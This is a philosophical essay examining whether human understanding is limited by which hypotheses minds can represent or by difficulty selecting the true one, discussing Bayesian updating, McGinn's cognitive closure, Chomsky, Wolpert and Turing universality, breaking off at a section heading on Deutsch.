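# Are Human Minds Limited by the Hypotheses They Can Represent, or by Finding the True One?

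## What it means for a hypothesis to be available to a mind

People who write about the limits of human understanding often conflate two claims. The representation claim is that a human mind cannot represent some truths. The selection claim is that people can represent nearly any hypothesis but have difficulty finding the true one from the evidence of their senses. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) attributes the representation claim to the linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Colin McGinn. The selection claim comes more from computer models of learning, whose builders can easily define an enormous set of hypotheses but have trouble searching it. Which limit holds people back depends on what it means for a hypothesis to be available to a mind, and "available" has more than one meaning.

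### Bayes' rule and the two bags

A hypothesis is a candidate description of how some part of the world works, definite enough to favour some observations over others. "The door seal on the fridge leaks" qualifies because it makes frost near the door more likely than frost at the back, while "Something is wrong with the fridge" barely qualifies. A veridical hypothesis is one that is true.

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the effect of evidence on belief. The prior, $P(h)$, is the probability that a learner gives to hypothesis $h$ before counting the evidence at hand. The likelihood, $P(d \mid h)$, is the probability of observing the data $d$ if $h$ were true. Multiply the two, divide by the sum of the same product over every hypothesis on the list, and the result is the posterior, the probability that $h$ deserves once the data are in:

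$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

The cognitive scientist Amy Perfors (2012) gives a small example in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*. A friend called Elmo has two bags of jellybeans. Bag A holds one black bean, one red and two yellow, and bag B holds two yellow beans. Elmo picks a bag, with no preference between them, so the prior for each is 0.5. He pulls out a yellow bean, which has a likelihood of 0.5 under bag A and 1 under bag B. The posterior for bag B is therefore 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or 66.7%. Elmo draws twice more, putting the bean back and mixing the bag before each draw, and gets yellow both times. Three yellows in a row have a likelihood of 0.125 under bag A, and the posterior for bag B rises to 88.9%. Each yellow bean doubles the odds in favor of bag B, from 1 to 1 before the first draw to 8 to 1 after the third.

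The sum at the bottom of the formula includes only the hypotheses on the list. Suppose Elmo had really drawn from a third bag, with nine yellow beans and one green, which had not occurred to anyone. Three yellows would then be likely (about 73%), but the learner would still finish at 88.9% for bag B, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the omission. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (Wu, 2026) makes the general point that updating explains how probability moves among hypotheses the learner already has, and that the origin of those hypotheses needs a separate explanation. Even the priors depend on how the learner draws up the list. Wu uses the philosopher David Hume's example of a die with one mark on four faces and a different mark on the other two. A learner who lists the six faces and spreads belief evenly over them gives the more common mark a probability of two thirds, while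 a learner who lists the two marks and does the same gives it one half.

### The latent and the explicit space

The learner in the jellybean example could have thought of a third bag, and simply didn't. That is a different predicament from being unable to think of one, and Perfors has a pair of terms for the difference. The latent hypothesis space is every hypothesis that a mind or program could represent, whether or not it ever does. The explicit hypothesis space is the few hypotheses that it is actually considering. (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum had drawn much the same line in 2007, as Wu points out.)

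Perfors's analogy is an ordinary English typewriter with an endless supply of paper. Someone could use it to type *The Tempest*, but not to produce a Vermeer or a poem in Russian. All the documents the machine could produce make up its latent space, and the sheets typed so far make up its explicit space. Only typed sheets can be read, edited or destroyed. The latent space exists without anyone writing it out, because the keys and the carriage determine it, much as the structure of the brain determines the human one. The analogy also shows that an infinite space can have gaps, since the typewriter could produce endless different documents but never an oil painting. On Perfors's account, learning never adds anything to the latent space.

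Perfors uses the distinction to answer a well-known puzzle from Fodor, who argued that nobody can acquire a concept by testing hypotheses, because framing the hypothesis already requires the concept. He concluded that most of our everyday concepts, including "carburetor", must be innate. Perfors replies that the argument is trivially true of the latent space, since anyone who comes to think about carburetors must have had a brain capable of it, but wrong about the explicit space. A learner can test a hypothesis only once it is explicit, but some earlier step made it explicit, and that step need not have been a test of the same hypothesis.

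That earlier step is proposal, which brings a hypothesis from the latent space into the explicit one. Psychologists mostly call it hypothesis generation. A program that fits bell curves to data does it by adjusting the mean or spread of its current curve, and a typist does it by pressing different keys. Testing means comparing the hypotheses in the explicit space with the evidence, and Bayes' rule is the standard for doing that well. Selection is the whole process of proposing and testing hypotheses until one is accepted.

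People can fail to think of a hypothesis that they would rate highly if they were given it. *Explanation impacts hypothesis generation, but not evaluation, during learning* (Brockbank and Walker, 2022) reports an experiment in which 86 students saw eight fishing lures, each made of two stacked shapes, and learned which ones had caught a fish. The rule was that a lure works if its bottom shape is pointy. Half the students explained each result in writing, while the others described the lure. When asked afterwards for the best rule, 51.2% of the explainers gave a correct one, compared with 18.6% of the describers. Everyone then rated six rules they were given, and both groups rated the correct one near the top of the scale. It seems that many of the describers could represent the rule and see its merits but had not thought of it themselves. The students could see the eight results while rating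 the rules but had to write their own from memory, which may explain some of the gap between proposing the rule and recognizing it, although scores on a memory check did not predict who had found the rule.

Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2017), in *Where do hypotheses come from?*, describe the same split across a larger body of research. People come close to Bayes' rule when the experimenter gives them the hypotheses, at least on everyday matters such as how long an event will last. When they have to generate the hypotheses themselves, they come up with only some of them and make systematic errors in judgement.

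### Three ways to miss a truth

A mind may miss a truth because it cannot represent it. Boudry and colleagues remark that dogs will never understand prime numbers. A dog can watch its owner share out seven biscuits every evening without ever thinking that seven has no divisors but itself and one. But a mind can represent a truth without being able to picture it. Mathematicians can work out that a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, has sixteen corners, and can describe its symmetries, though probably none of them can visualize one as they can a cube.

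A person may also be able to represent the true hypothesis and still never think of it. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, describe someone who reasons impeccably about a choice of career, using a select set of considerations, but overlooks health. She knows that jobs can affect people's health, but this doesn't come to mind when she is choosing.

Even when someone proposes the true hypothesis, testing can mislead them. A driver whose car won't start correctly suspects the battery, but rules it out when the dashboard lights up, not knowing that a weak battery can run the lights and still fail to turn the engine. Bad luck can also mislead a learner who applies Bayes' rule correctly. If the beans come from bag A, three in a row will be yellow one time in eight, and the learner will then favour bag B. Testing can also leave the question undecided. The forum post *Inference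 Speed is Not Unbounded* gives the example of guessing a sibling's sex. Without relevant evidence, brother and sister remain about equally likely, however hard one thinks.

Telling an unrepresentable truth from an unproposed one is harder than these examples suggest. Steele and Stefánsson call both "limited awareness", and say that for decision making the line between lacking a concept and being absent-minded is "far from sharp". Early industrialists, for example, did not consider a global greenhouse effect, which was well beyond the science of their day. The book classes this as a lack of conceptual resources, but people with the same kind of brain later formed the idea. In Perfors's terms, the idea was in the human latent space all along, but the industrialists had not proposed it, and probably had not proposed many of the intermediate ideas either.

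Anyone who finds a true hypothesis proves that a human mind can represent it, but a failure to find one, however long it lasts, could mean either that people can't represent it or that they can and haven't yet found it.

Nor is it always a mistake to leave a hypothesis unproposed. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, study a learner that makes predictions with a simple family of rules and can pay to open a richer one. Let $p$ be the probability that it needs the richer family, $\Delta$ the loss per prediction from doing without when it does need it, $\delta$ the loss per prediction from opening it needlessly, $H$ the number of predictions still to make and $c$ the price. Opening the richer family now, as against never, is worth

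$$H\,[\,p\Delta - (1-p)\delta\,] - c$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $p = 0.7$, $\Delta = 0.3$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $c = 4$. With ten predictions to go, the benefit is 1.95, which is less than $c$. With thirty, it is 5.85, so the learner should open the richer family, although the evidence is the same. In the environment that Li and colleagues built, the richer family becomes the more probable explanation long before opening it is worthwhile, except at the lowest values of $c$. So a mind that is short of time can be right to leave a truth in its latent space, even when it has good reason to suspect that something is there.

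### Bounded spaces and hard selection

A latent space is bounded if it leaves out some truth about the world, and unbounded otherwise. The representation claim is that the human space is bounded. The selection claim usually says only that people can represent *nearly* any hypothesis, so the human space could still leave out a few truths. Its main assertion, that selection is hard, is logically independent of whether the space is bounded, so a mind with either kind of space could find selection hard or easy.

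A learner who can conceive only of Elmo's two bags has a bounded hypothesis space and can easily select from it. A few draws will usually show which bag it is, but the learner can never learn anything else about the world.

Selection can also be hard in a bounded space. Suppose a program can represent only one kind of hypothesis, the possible 128-bit keys to a message in a modern cipher. There are about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ such keys. The program can easily test a key by trying it on the message, but at a billion billion keys a second, testing them all would take hundreds of times the age of the universe.

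*Towards a universal language of concepts* (Parab, 2026) reviews attempts to treat human concepts as computer programs. One of the languages it covers has only two basic operations, K and S. K takes two inputs and returns the first. S takes three, feeds the third to each of the other two, and applies the first result to the second. Together they can express any function that a computer can calculate, which makes the space of expressions about as close to unbounded as any that has been written down. But this space is so large that researchers end up adding ready-made parts and confining the learner to one domain, such as arithmetic or text editing, which makes learning quicker and the language less general.

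Nobody has built a learner that has an unbounded hypothesis space and can easily select from it, though the definitions allow one. A reasoner with unlimited computing power and plentiful evidence would qualify. Perfors reports that a larger space does not necessarily require more data. For example, models that search over kinds of hypothesis as well as individual hypotheses may need no more data than models with smaller spaces. She notes that whether a learner can search the larger space efficiently is a separate question.

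A proof that people can represent every truth would therefore not make the true hypothesis any easier to select, and a demonstration that people search badly would not show that their latent space is complete. The evidence on the two claims comes from philosophical argument, mathematical proof, experiments on people, the history of science and discoveries by AI systems. Proofs can establish what a space contains or how much computation a search requires, whereas experiments and historical cases almost all concern truths that somebody eventually found.

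## Philosophical arguments that some truths are beyond human thought

Philosophers who defend the representation claim often begin with other animals. Chomsky (2014) remarks in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* that no amount of training will teach a rat to run a maze that depends on prime numbers, because rats lack the concept. David Wolpert, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, suspects in an essay excerpted by the institute that his dog cannot imagine that the can holding the dog's food began as rock. If every other species has some truths it cannot grasp, it would be strange if humans had none.

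People can name truths a rat or a dog misses because they can think those truths themselves, but they can't name a truth that no human can think. Those who claim such truths exist therefore need another way to show that the human latent space is bounded. They have looked for it mainly in how people form concepts and in how brains evolved.

### Closure, mysteries and boundedness

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave the claim its usual definition in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property of the world, or to a theory, if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of it. Closure is normally relative to a kind of mind, so armadillos can be closed to arithmetic even though people aren't. A property is no less real because some minds are closed to it. Monkeys presumably cannot form the idea of an electron, but electrons still exist.

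Closure requires an obstacle in the thinker that more time or money could not remove, even in principle. In Perfors's terms, the truth has to be missing from the latent space. Some permanent ignorance therefore does not count as closure. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, point out that no one can observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe, but that this is because of where we are, and a cleverer species here could not do so either.

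McGinn's main example is the property of the brain that explains consciousness, which he calls P. He is sure that P exists and is not miraculous, but he thinks people have no way to grasp it. Introspection acquaints us with our experiences but not with how they depend on the brain. Perception presents things laid out in space, and McGinn doubts that readers can imagine any visible feature of a brain that would make it less puzzling that the brain is conscious.

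That leaves inference, which is how scientists arrive at things they cannot see. McGinn argues that inference works by extending what we observe. We get the idea of a molecule, for example, by imagining ordinary objects made much smaller. Extending what we observe in a brain only gives us ideas of more physical things. He also argues that physical data need only physical explanations, so we would never have to introduce P to explain what we observe in a brain.

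McGinn predicts that even more intelligent descendants, with far larger frontal lobes, will still be stumped if they form their concepts from perception and introspection as we do. Jerry Fodor summed up the position in *too hard for our kind of mind*, a review for the London Review of Books, as saying that either we are not smart enough for the problem or we are "smart in the wrong way". Fodor thought that these might amount to the same thing, but for McGinn they differ, because only a different kind of mind could solve the problem.

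In *Problems in Philosophy*, McGinn (1993) extended the diagnosis to free will, the self, meaning and knowledge, and conjectured that humans understand a subject by finding its basic elements and the laws by which they combine. In physics, objects are built from particles; in linguistics, sentences from words; and in geometry, figures from lines and planes. He calls this CALM, for "combinatorial atomism with lawlike mappings". Consciousness does not seem to be assembled from brain parts as a sentence is from words, so the method fails and we are left baffled.

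McGinn illustrates this with a race of intelligent beings who can conceive of gaps between objects but not of gaps inside them. They would find it deeply puzzling that anyone can squeeze a sponge or cut a loaf. They could not conceive of the explanation, elementary to us, that objects consist of small parts with space between them. They might well conclude that compression is a miracle, or that it doesn't really happen, and McGinn thinks our own philosophers have reacted to consciousness in much the same ways.

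The story shows that closure is a coherent idea and that it would feel from the inside like a deep philosophical problem, though an ordinary unsolved problem can feel like that too. Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, objects that economics, epidemiology and climate science do not fit CALM because they rely on statistics. The objection is fair for much of economics and epidemiology, but climate science is a doubtful example because climate models divide the atmosphere into cells and apply physical laws to each. McGinn does not claim to have proved anything. He asks readers to treat his hypothesis with respect but says they need not believe it. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, concludes that the thesis expresses an intuition and isn't properly an argument.

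McGinn took much of his framework from Chomsky, who in the 1970s distinguished problems, which fall within human cognitive capacities, from mysteries, which do not. A problem can go unsolved for centuries. Nobody knew how heredity worked until the twentieth century, but the answer turned out to be well within our capacities.

Chomsky argues that some questions are mysteries humans cannot solve, because the inborn structure that gives us our abilities also limits them. The genes that let an embryo grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings. Children learn their parents' grammar from a limited sample of sentences, which Chomsky explains by supposing that they start with only a narrow range of possible grammars. A learner with ten grammars to choose from needs far less evidence than one with a million, but can never learn the ones left out. In *What kind of creatures are we*, Chomsky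 argues that science works similarly. He says the mind supplies a limited array of "admissible hypotheses", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, and that without this array we would never get from scanty evidence to a good theory. He expects the limits to apply even to the questions we can ask. Critics call this view "mysterianism", but Chomsky considers it a truism.

Chomsky's argument is compatible with two different limits. He writes that the excluded hypotheses are either inaccessible to us altogether or too remote to be accessible in practice. The first would bound the set of hypotheses humans can represent, as the representation claim holds, while the second is a version of the selection claim. Fast learning from little evidence is consistent with both, because a learner could manage it either by having no other hypotheses or by having many and nearly always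 trying the same few first.

McGinn draws a similar distinction between bias and closure. A mind is biased against a question if its faculties suit other questions better, but it may still answer the question in a roundabout way. For example, people might slowly work out, with textbooks, the grammar of an alien language that no human child could pick up by ear. He compares the mind to a Swiss army knife, on which a blade meant for one job can sometimes do another. So evidence that some theories don't come naturally to people is evidence of bias, and establishing closure requires a further argument that none of our other faculties could reach them.

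Fodor's argument is the most general. He held that minds are "epistemically bounded", meaning that their organization significantly constrains what they can believe. Every psychological theory has to give the mind some built-in structure, because things without any, like bricks, don't learn. Fodor found it hard to see how a theory could do this without implying that some beliefs are out of reach. Vlerick, who sets out the argument step by step, accepts that structure brings constraints, but not that they must block any important truth. The hypotheses a mind can't entertain might all be false, or might only restate what it can already express. Fodor's belief that our basic concepts are innate gave him another reason for pessimism, since nothing guarantees that a fixed stock of concepts includes the ones that true science requires.

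Thomas Nagel comes closer than the others to naming something that people cannot conceive. In an essay on bats, he argued that we have no idea what it is like to find one's way by echolocation. McGinn compares us to someone born blind, who cannot grasp what it is like to see red. Such an experience may be as simple as a shade of colour, but we could not conceive of it using the concepts we have, however clever we were. McGinn concludes that we cannot have a full theory of how brains produce experience. Such a theory would explain how a bat's brain produces the bat's experience, and to understand it we would have to know what that experience is like, which we can't.

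The bat's experience may well be beyond us, but it is an odd example of a missing hypothesis, because a hypothesis has to make some observations more likely than others. "Bats locate moths by timing the echoes of their calls" does this, and people can represent it. It is much less clear that knowing how the echoes feel would change what anyone should expect to observe. Someone could therefore accept everything Nagel wrote about bats and still think that people can represent every hypothesis that evidence could bear on. Nagel was less pessimistic about bats than McGinn, and speculated that we might one day describe experience in objective terms that did not depend on having had it. He also argued, more generally, that reality may have properties we can never grasp. This follows if the world does not depend on our minds, but it shows only that such properties are possible.

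### Wolpert's arguments from evolution

Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, argues that some truths are likely to be beyond human thought. Gram for gram, only the heart and the liver use as much energy as the brain. High intelligence has also been very rare in the history of life, which suggests to him that its disadvantages to a species usually outweigh its benefits. If so, natural selection should have given people roughly the minimum intelligence that a social omnivore needed to survive in the forests and savannas of Africa. If a complete science requires an ability that was neither useful there nor a side effect of one that was, people probably lack it.

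The argument's weak point is its "if". Understanding quarks did not help people survive on the savanna, yet they managed it, so at least some of the abilities that physics requires were by-products of others. We cannot tell from the resources brains require whether the rest were too. Wolpert recognizes this difficulty and suggests that culture and technology built on each other, taking people far beyond what survival required. He mentions several limitations, including that people can hold only about seven items in mind at once, which severely limits them unless they can write things down.

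Wolpert's next argument is statistical. He gives each species a 1 if it has all the mental abilities needed to understand physical reality completely, and a 0 if it doesn't. We can't score ourselves, because we don't know what we might be missing. But every other species that has ever lived gets a 0, because some of our science is beyond it. Wolpert then applies Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting the next case from a run of earlier ones, and concludes that we almost certainly deserve a 0 too.

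He doesn't work out the figures, but it is easy to do. Suppose that every species has the same unknown chance $\theta$ of scoring 1, and that before looking we think all values of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally likely. If $n$ species have all scored 0, the probability that the next one scores 1 is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 \theta\,(1-\theta)^n\,d\theta}{\int_0^1 (1-\theta)^n\,d\theta} = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

The answer is one half before any species are examined, 1 in 12 (about 8%) after ten, and about one in a billion after a billion.

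Such a tiny number should arouse suspicion, and it depends partly on which species we count. If we count only the seven other living species of great ape, because their brains are most like ours, the chance that humans score 1 is 1 in 9, or about 11%. If we count only species that have developed written mathematics, there are no others to learn from, and the chance goes back to one half. Wolpert gives no reason for preferring all of life to either group, and the choice changes the answer by a factor of hundreds of millions.

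The rule also treats species as comparable draws, but they are not independent, because related species inherit similar brains. Hundreds of thousands of beetle species therefore provide far less evidence about intelligence than the same number of independent cases would. This matters less than it may seem, since even ten independent failures would leave only an 8% chance of success.

A more serious problem is that each species scored zero because it could not understand something that humans understand, so the data already show that humans differ from the other species in the ability the argument is about. The same rule would put the chance that humans can do calculus at one in a billion, because a billion other species cannot. It would also have gone wrong for writing, or any other ability that only humans have.

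One hypothesis is that there is a single threshold, and any species that passes it, as humans have, can represent every truth. Another is that there are more thresholds above ours. Under both, beetles, rats and dogs are certain to score 0. The likelihoods are therefore equal, so by Bayes' rule, observing even a billion such species would not change the odds between the two hypotheses.

Wolpert also extrapolates from the history of life. The most intelligent species of each age has tended to be more intelligent than that of the age before, and life as a whole has gained more kinds of mental ability, apart from setbacks from mass extinctions. If this continues, some future organism will have kinds of mental ability that nothing alive today has. He notes that big jumps have often come when many individuals combined into a larger one, as when single cells gave rise to animals.

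Some future species will probably be cleverer than people, but that does not mean it will have thoughts that people can't. Bats evolved echolocation, and people, who mostly lack it, worked out the physics and built sonar. A species could also surpass us by finding true hypotheses faster, without being able to represent any that we can't. The trend that Wolpert describes is as much a reason to expect better selection of hypotheses as a larger latent space.

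### Language, and the mathematics built on it

Wolpert's most original argument is about the form of human knowledge. Every mathematical proof is a finite series of statements, each a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet. Physics is written in mathematics, so it has the same form. So does human speech, which people developed for talking to each other. Either we have been very lucky and the structure of the universe fits the structure of our conversation, or our science captures only the part of reality that does fit. Wolpert imagines an ant that can describe the world only in terms of pheromone trails and is delighted to find that it needs nothing else.

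Wolpert sees another hint in category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes nearly all the others in terms of objects and the arrows between them. He suggests that this may reflect the simplicity of mathematicians' minds, though mathematicians often take it as a sign that mathematics itself is fundamentally simple.

Wolpert is interested in things we could not even describe. He distinguishes these from questions we can understand but will never answer, such as how many cells a particular dinosaur had. He also distinguishes them from statements that mathematicians have shown cannot be proved within a given system, since mathematicians can describe exactly what is missing. A paramecium, a single-celled organism that lives in ponds, has no notion of a question, and Wolpert wonders whether there is something equally basic that we have no notion of.

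For any given language, there are real numbers that no sentence picks out. Sentences are finite strings, so they can be listed, with the shortest first and those of equal length in alphabetical order. The mathematician Georg Cantor proved that the real numbers, which include all the infinite decimals, cannot be listed. If some constant of nature had a value that no sentence picks out, nobody could state it exactly in that language. People could still state it to as many decimal places as they liked, and no measurement could detect the difference, so this limit would do little harm to science.

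For larger gaps, Wolpert has to rely on the coincidence itself, which has a less worrying explanation. A medium need not resemble what it describes. A string of words can forecast a storm. Mathematicians write finite proofs about infinite sets, and logicians have studied systems whose sentences are infinitely long. Wolpert replies that such work refers to these things without directly grasping them. But the same is true of the tesseract, which people understand well even though they cannot picture it. He needs a case in which referring to something is not enough to understand it, and by his own account we could not recognize one.

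His essay is itself a finite string of symbols, so if such strings are inadequate, his argument may be too. He acknowledges this and compares his position to that of mathematicians, who trust their theorems even though they cannot prove from within a system that it is free of contradictions. The comparison is a reasonable defence against the charge that he refutes himself, but it isn't a reason to believe his argument.

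### Having a theory without grasping it

Much of the case for closure rests on bafflement, which Vlerick and Boudry argue is evidence of psychological rather than representational closure. Psychological closure means that humans cannot, even in principle, grasp a true theory intuitively, even when they have it. Representational closure means that they cannot, even in principle, produce the true theory of something. Only representational closure would limit the hypotheses humans can represent.

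Quantum mechanics shows that people can calculate with a theory without being able to picture what it describes. When a physicist fires electrons at a screen through a barrier with two slits, the theory assigns each slit a number, called an amplitude, for every point on the screen. To get the probability that an electron lands at a point, the physicist adds the two amplitudes and squares the result. At some points the amplitudes are equal and opposite, say 0.1 and −0.1. With only one slit open, the probability is 0.01. With both open it is zero, so giving the electrons a second way through stops them from arriving there. (In general, amplitudes are complex numbers, but the principle is the same.) A schoolchild could do this sum, and physicists have found that it gives the right answers, but hardly anyone would claim they can picture what the electron is doing.

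Vlerick and Boudry describe four predicaments that a person could be in, depending on whether the true theory is within reach and whether the person has an intuitive grasp of a theory. For quantum phenomena they would look like this:

| Predicament | What it would mean for quantum phenomena |
|---|---|
| People can reach the true theory and grasp it | Quantum mechanics is broadly right, and people can come to find it natural |
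| People can neither reach the true theory nor grasp it | The true theory is something else, which nobody could produce and which would baffle us even if someone handed it over |
| People cannot reach the true theory but grasp a false one | The true theory is out of reach, and people feel at home with a wrong picture, such as electrons circling like little planets |
| People can reach the true theory but cannot grasp it | Quantum mechanics is broadly right, and physicists can use it but never find it intuitive |

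Vlerick and Boudry think we may well be in the last of these, and accuse McGinn of overlooking it. McGinn finds that no account of consciousness makes intuitive sense, and infers that no true account is available. By that reasoning, someone in 1900 could have ruled out quantum mechanics. What seems unintuitive now may also not always seem so. People once found it absurd that the earth moves, or that solid objects are mostly empty space, and many now accept both easily.

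The same distinction weakens one of Chomsky's historical arguments. Isaac Newton thought it absurd that one body could act on another across empty space, though his own law of gravity seemed to require it. Chomsky argues that scientists never overcame the absurdity. Instead, they stopped trying to make the world intelligible and settled for intelligible theories about it. If so, they had a very good theory of something they couldn't grasp, which is psychological closure. John Locke, writing in Newton's time, concluded that a true science of matter was forever beyond us, and even McGinn concedes that Locke now looks wrong.

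The criticism of McGinn is fair where he asks readers to imagine a feature of the brain that would dispel the mystery, since failing to imagine it is a fact about their intuitions. It is less fair to his argument about inference, which claims that people could never form the concept of P. That is a claim about representation and needs its own answer. Quantum mechanics supplies part of the answer, because physicists formed the concept of amplitudes that cancel each other, which are not smaller versions of anything we observe. McGinn allows that a freer kind of inference may exist, but insists that it would still lead only to the physical. But he considers the study of experience and the study of the brain separately, and researchers can combine them by matching what people report with what their brains are doing. To establish closure, he would need to show why that must fail too.

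Vlerick and Boudry say only that McGinn has not shown that the human mind is closed to some things, and they do not claim to have shown that it is open to everything.

### Minds with tools and with one another

Vlerick objects more broadly that biological limits on thought do not entail that any part of the world is closed to us. He distinguishes a representation from the thing it represents. An English speaker and a French speaker use different words to report that the cat is on the mat, but both are talking about the same cat. Similarly, one creature might locate a point by its coordinates, and another by dividing space into smaller and smaller boxes. Neither may be able to think in the other's way, but each can locate the point as precisely as it likes. So even if aliens think in ways we could never share, they might not know of anything that we can't represent.

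That shows that a limited set of representations could be enough, but not that ours is, because some systems are weaker than others. Someone who could express lengths only as fractions of whole numbers could never state the exact diagonal of a square with sides one unit long, because its length is the square root of two, which no such fraction equals. Vlerick's two creatures do equally well because he has given them equally good systems.

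Vlerick's other objection is that Fodor, Chomsky and McGinn all judge human thought by what the unaided brain can do. McGinn compared our intellectual limits to our physical ones, saying that people can walk and swim but should not try to fly. Vlerick replies that people do fly, in aeroplanes. Tools extend thought too. With pencil and paper, a ten-year-old can solve problems that an unaided adult could not. Science likewise depends on instruments, writing, mathematics, and large numbers of people who learn from each other and from earlier generations.

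Tools and other people can extend what a person can identify. A colour-blind man can learn which things are red by asking his wife, and a chemist can use litmus paper to identify acids that are too dangerous to taste. Such help can also lead people to ideas they would not have reached alone. Immanuel Kant held that the human mind had to conceive of space and time as absolute. Albert Einstein, with the help of mathematics and other people's measurements, conceived of them differently. If Kant was right about the unaided mind, this help allowed Einstein to think beyond its limits.

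A defender of closure can draw on Wolpert, who accepts that tools have enormously increased our abilities but doubts that they have given us any wholly new ones. Telescopes extend sight, and computers carry out steps that people could in principle do by hand. Evolution can only modify bodies it has already produced, and Wolpert suspects that culture is similarly limited by the minds that began it.

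Some of Vlerick's examples also depend on somebody who already has the idea. The colour-blind man can ask his wife because she sees red, but if a truth were beyond every human being, there would be no one to ask. The litmus paper is a better example for his purpose, since it turns red whether or not anyone can taste the acid, but someone still had to think of acids as a kind of thing worth testing for. And people did reach Einstein's theory. Each such success shows that a supposed limit was not a limit, but it is little evidence about whether there are real ones, because a truth that nobody can think would never get onto the optimists' long list of successes.

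Vlerick's strongest reply is that anyone who says people are closed to something must show that no tool people could ever make would help, and nobody can foresee all future tools. Aristotle, for example, could not have foreseen the tools Einstein had. This is a good answer to anyone who claims that closure is certain. But optimists can't foresee all future tools either, so they can't promise that there will always be one that helps. Vlerick accepts this, and says that some aspects of the world may turn out to be beyond us.

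### Pointing to an unthinkable truth

No one can state a truth that humans cannot think, because stating it would require thinking it. That is why Fodor and Chomsky never offer an example, and why McGinn names a question about consciousness but doesn't answer it. The lack of an answer is weak evidence that the answer is beyond human thought, since people may be able to represent the true theory of consciousness but not have found it yet.

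Wolpert similarly concludes that we can never definitely rule out that something lies beyond our conception, and that in practice we can never say that it does. He hopes that minds more capable than ours, perhaps artificial ones, may be able to tell us.

Still, we can sometimes prove that a thing exists without producing an example. In any group of 367 people, at least two share a birthday, even if we don't know which two. The proof works because we know exactly how many birthdays there are. Cantor's argument about real numbers similarly relies on our knowing exactly what a finite string is. A comparable proof about human thought would require an exact account of what a human mind can represent. McGinn wanted such an account but admitted that he didn't have one. He compared it to the grammar of human languages, because it would define what reason can reach as that grammar defines what children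 can learn. The arguments that he and the others give instead rest mostly on the fact that humans are animals, and they make it plausible that some truths are beyond us.

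## The argument that human minds can represent anything computable

If the human mind is a kind of computer, we can use computer science to define exactly what it can represent. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a simple machine that can carry out every computation that any other computer can. Some cognitive scientists believe that people have the same ability. They infer that people can in principle represent any thought that a mind that works by computation could have, however intelligent that mind is. If they are right, the representation claim is false for every truth that a program could express.

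### Turing universality

Turing modeled his machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper, which is what "computer" meant in his day. A Turing machine has a long tape divided into squares, each holding one symbol from a short list. The machine reads one square at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states, which stand in for the person's states of mind. For each combination of state and symbol, a table of rules determines what the machine writes on the square, which way it moves and which state it goes into next.

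A machine whose table is for adding can only add. But Turing showed how to write a table for a machine that reads a description of any other machine from its tape and does what that machine would do. The same machine can therefore add, play chess or forecast the weather, depending on the description. A system is Turing-universal if, given enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation that any computer can. Laptops are universal, apart from their limited memory. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that these computations include everything that anyone could work out by following definite steps. Nobody can prove it, because "following definite steps" is an informal idea, but mathematicians' attempts to make the idea precise have kept leading to the same set of computations.

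A surprisingly simple procedure can be universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation if given the right input. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) gives the example of Rule 110, whose input is a row of black and white squares. A square is black in the next row if it or its right-hand neighbour is black in the current one, unless the square and both its neighbours are all black. Otherwise it is white. Writing 1 for black and 0 for white, and starting from a single black square, the first six rows are 1, 11, 111, 1101, 11111 and 110001, with the pattern growing to the left.

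Some systems cannot compute everything that is computable. A machine with a fixed number of states and no tape to write on cannot check whether the brackets match in formulas of every length, because with enough open brackets it runs out of states to count them. With a tape, it can. A second tape might make the machine faster, but would not let it compute anything more.

### Rule and Piantadosi's argument

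Rule and Piantadosi, psychologists at Berkeley, assume that the mind is a computation and infer that concepts, as parts of the mind, must be computations too. They then argue that people are Turing-universal. A universal system can express every computation, and therefore every concept. So human minds have no expressive power left to gain, and a human could in principle express any concept that a computing system could have.

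Rule and Piantadosi give two main reasons for thinking that people are universal. First, Turing modelled his machine on a person. Second, many people master systems that are provably universal, such as programming languages, Rule 110 and the language with only the operations K and S. People can also reason about how these systems behave, which Rule and Piantadosi say would be provably impossible if people were not universal themselves.

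That claim is too strong, because anything that can tell eight patterns apart can follow Rule 110 for as many squares as it has room for. Suppose a trainer taught a pigeon to look at three squares and peck a black or white button according to the rule. Together, the pigeon and a long enough strip of squares would make a universal system that could run a program to pick out the prime numbers, even though the pigeon would know nothing about prime numbers.

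Rule and Piantadosi anticipate this, and say they mean that human minds can devise, carry out and analyse effectively any computation, not just follow the rules mechanically. This is a much bigger claim, and they have less evidence for it. Programmers understand many kinds of programs, including kinds that nobody had thought of a century ago. But other people wrote most of these programs, often trying to make them understandable, so they are a poor sample of all possible programs.

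Still, human learning is clearly very different from learning that serves a single purpose. A young indigo bunting, a migratory songbird, learns which way is north by finding the point around which the stars turn and remembering the pattern of stars there. In *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, the psychologist Susan Carey describes planetarium experiments in which the sky turned around a different point, and the birds later steered by that one instead. The bird can therefore learn to treat many different points in the sky as north. But Rule and Piantadosi point out that probably no amount of evidence would get this mechanism to form the concept of a carburetor. Its hypothesis space is bounded, and human learning has no such obvious limit.

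### Deutsch's universal explainers

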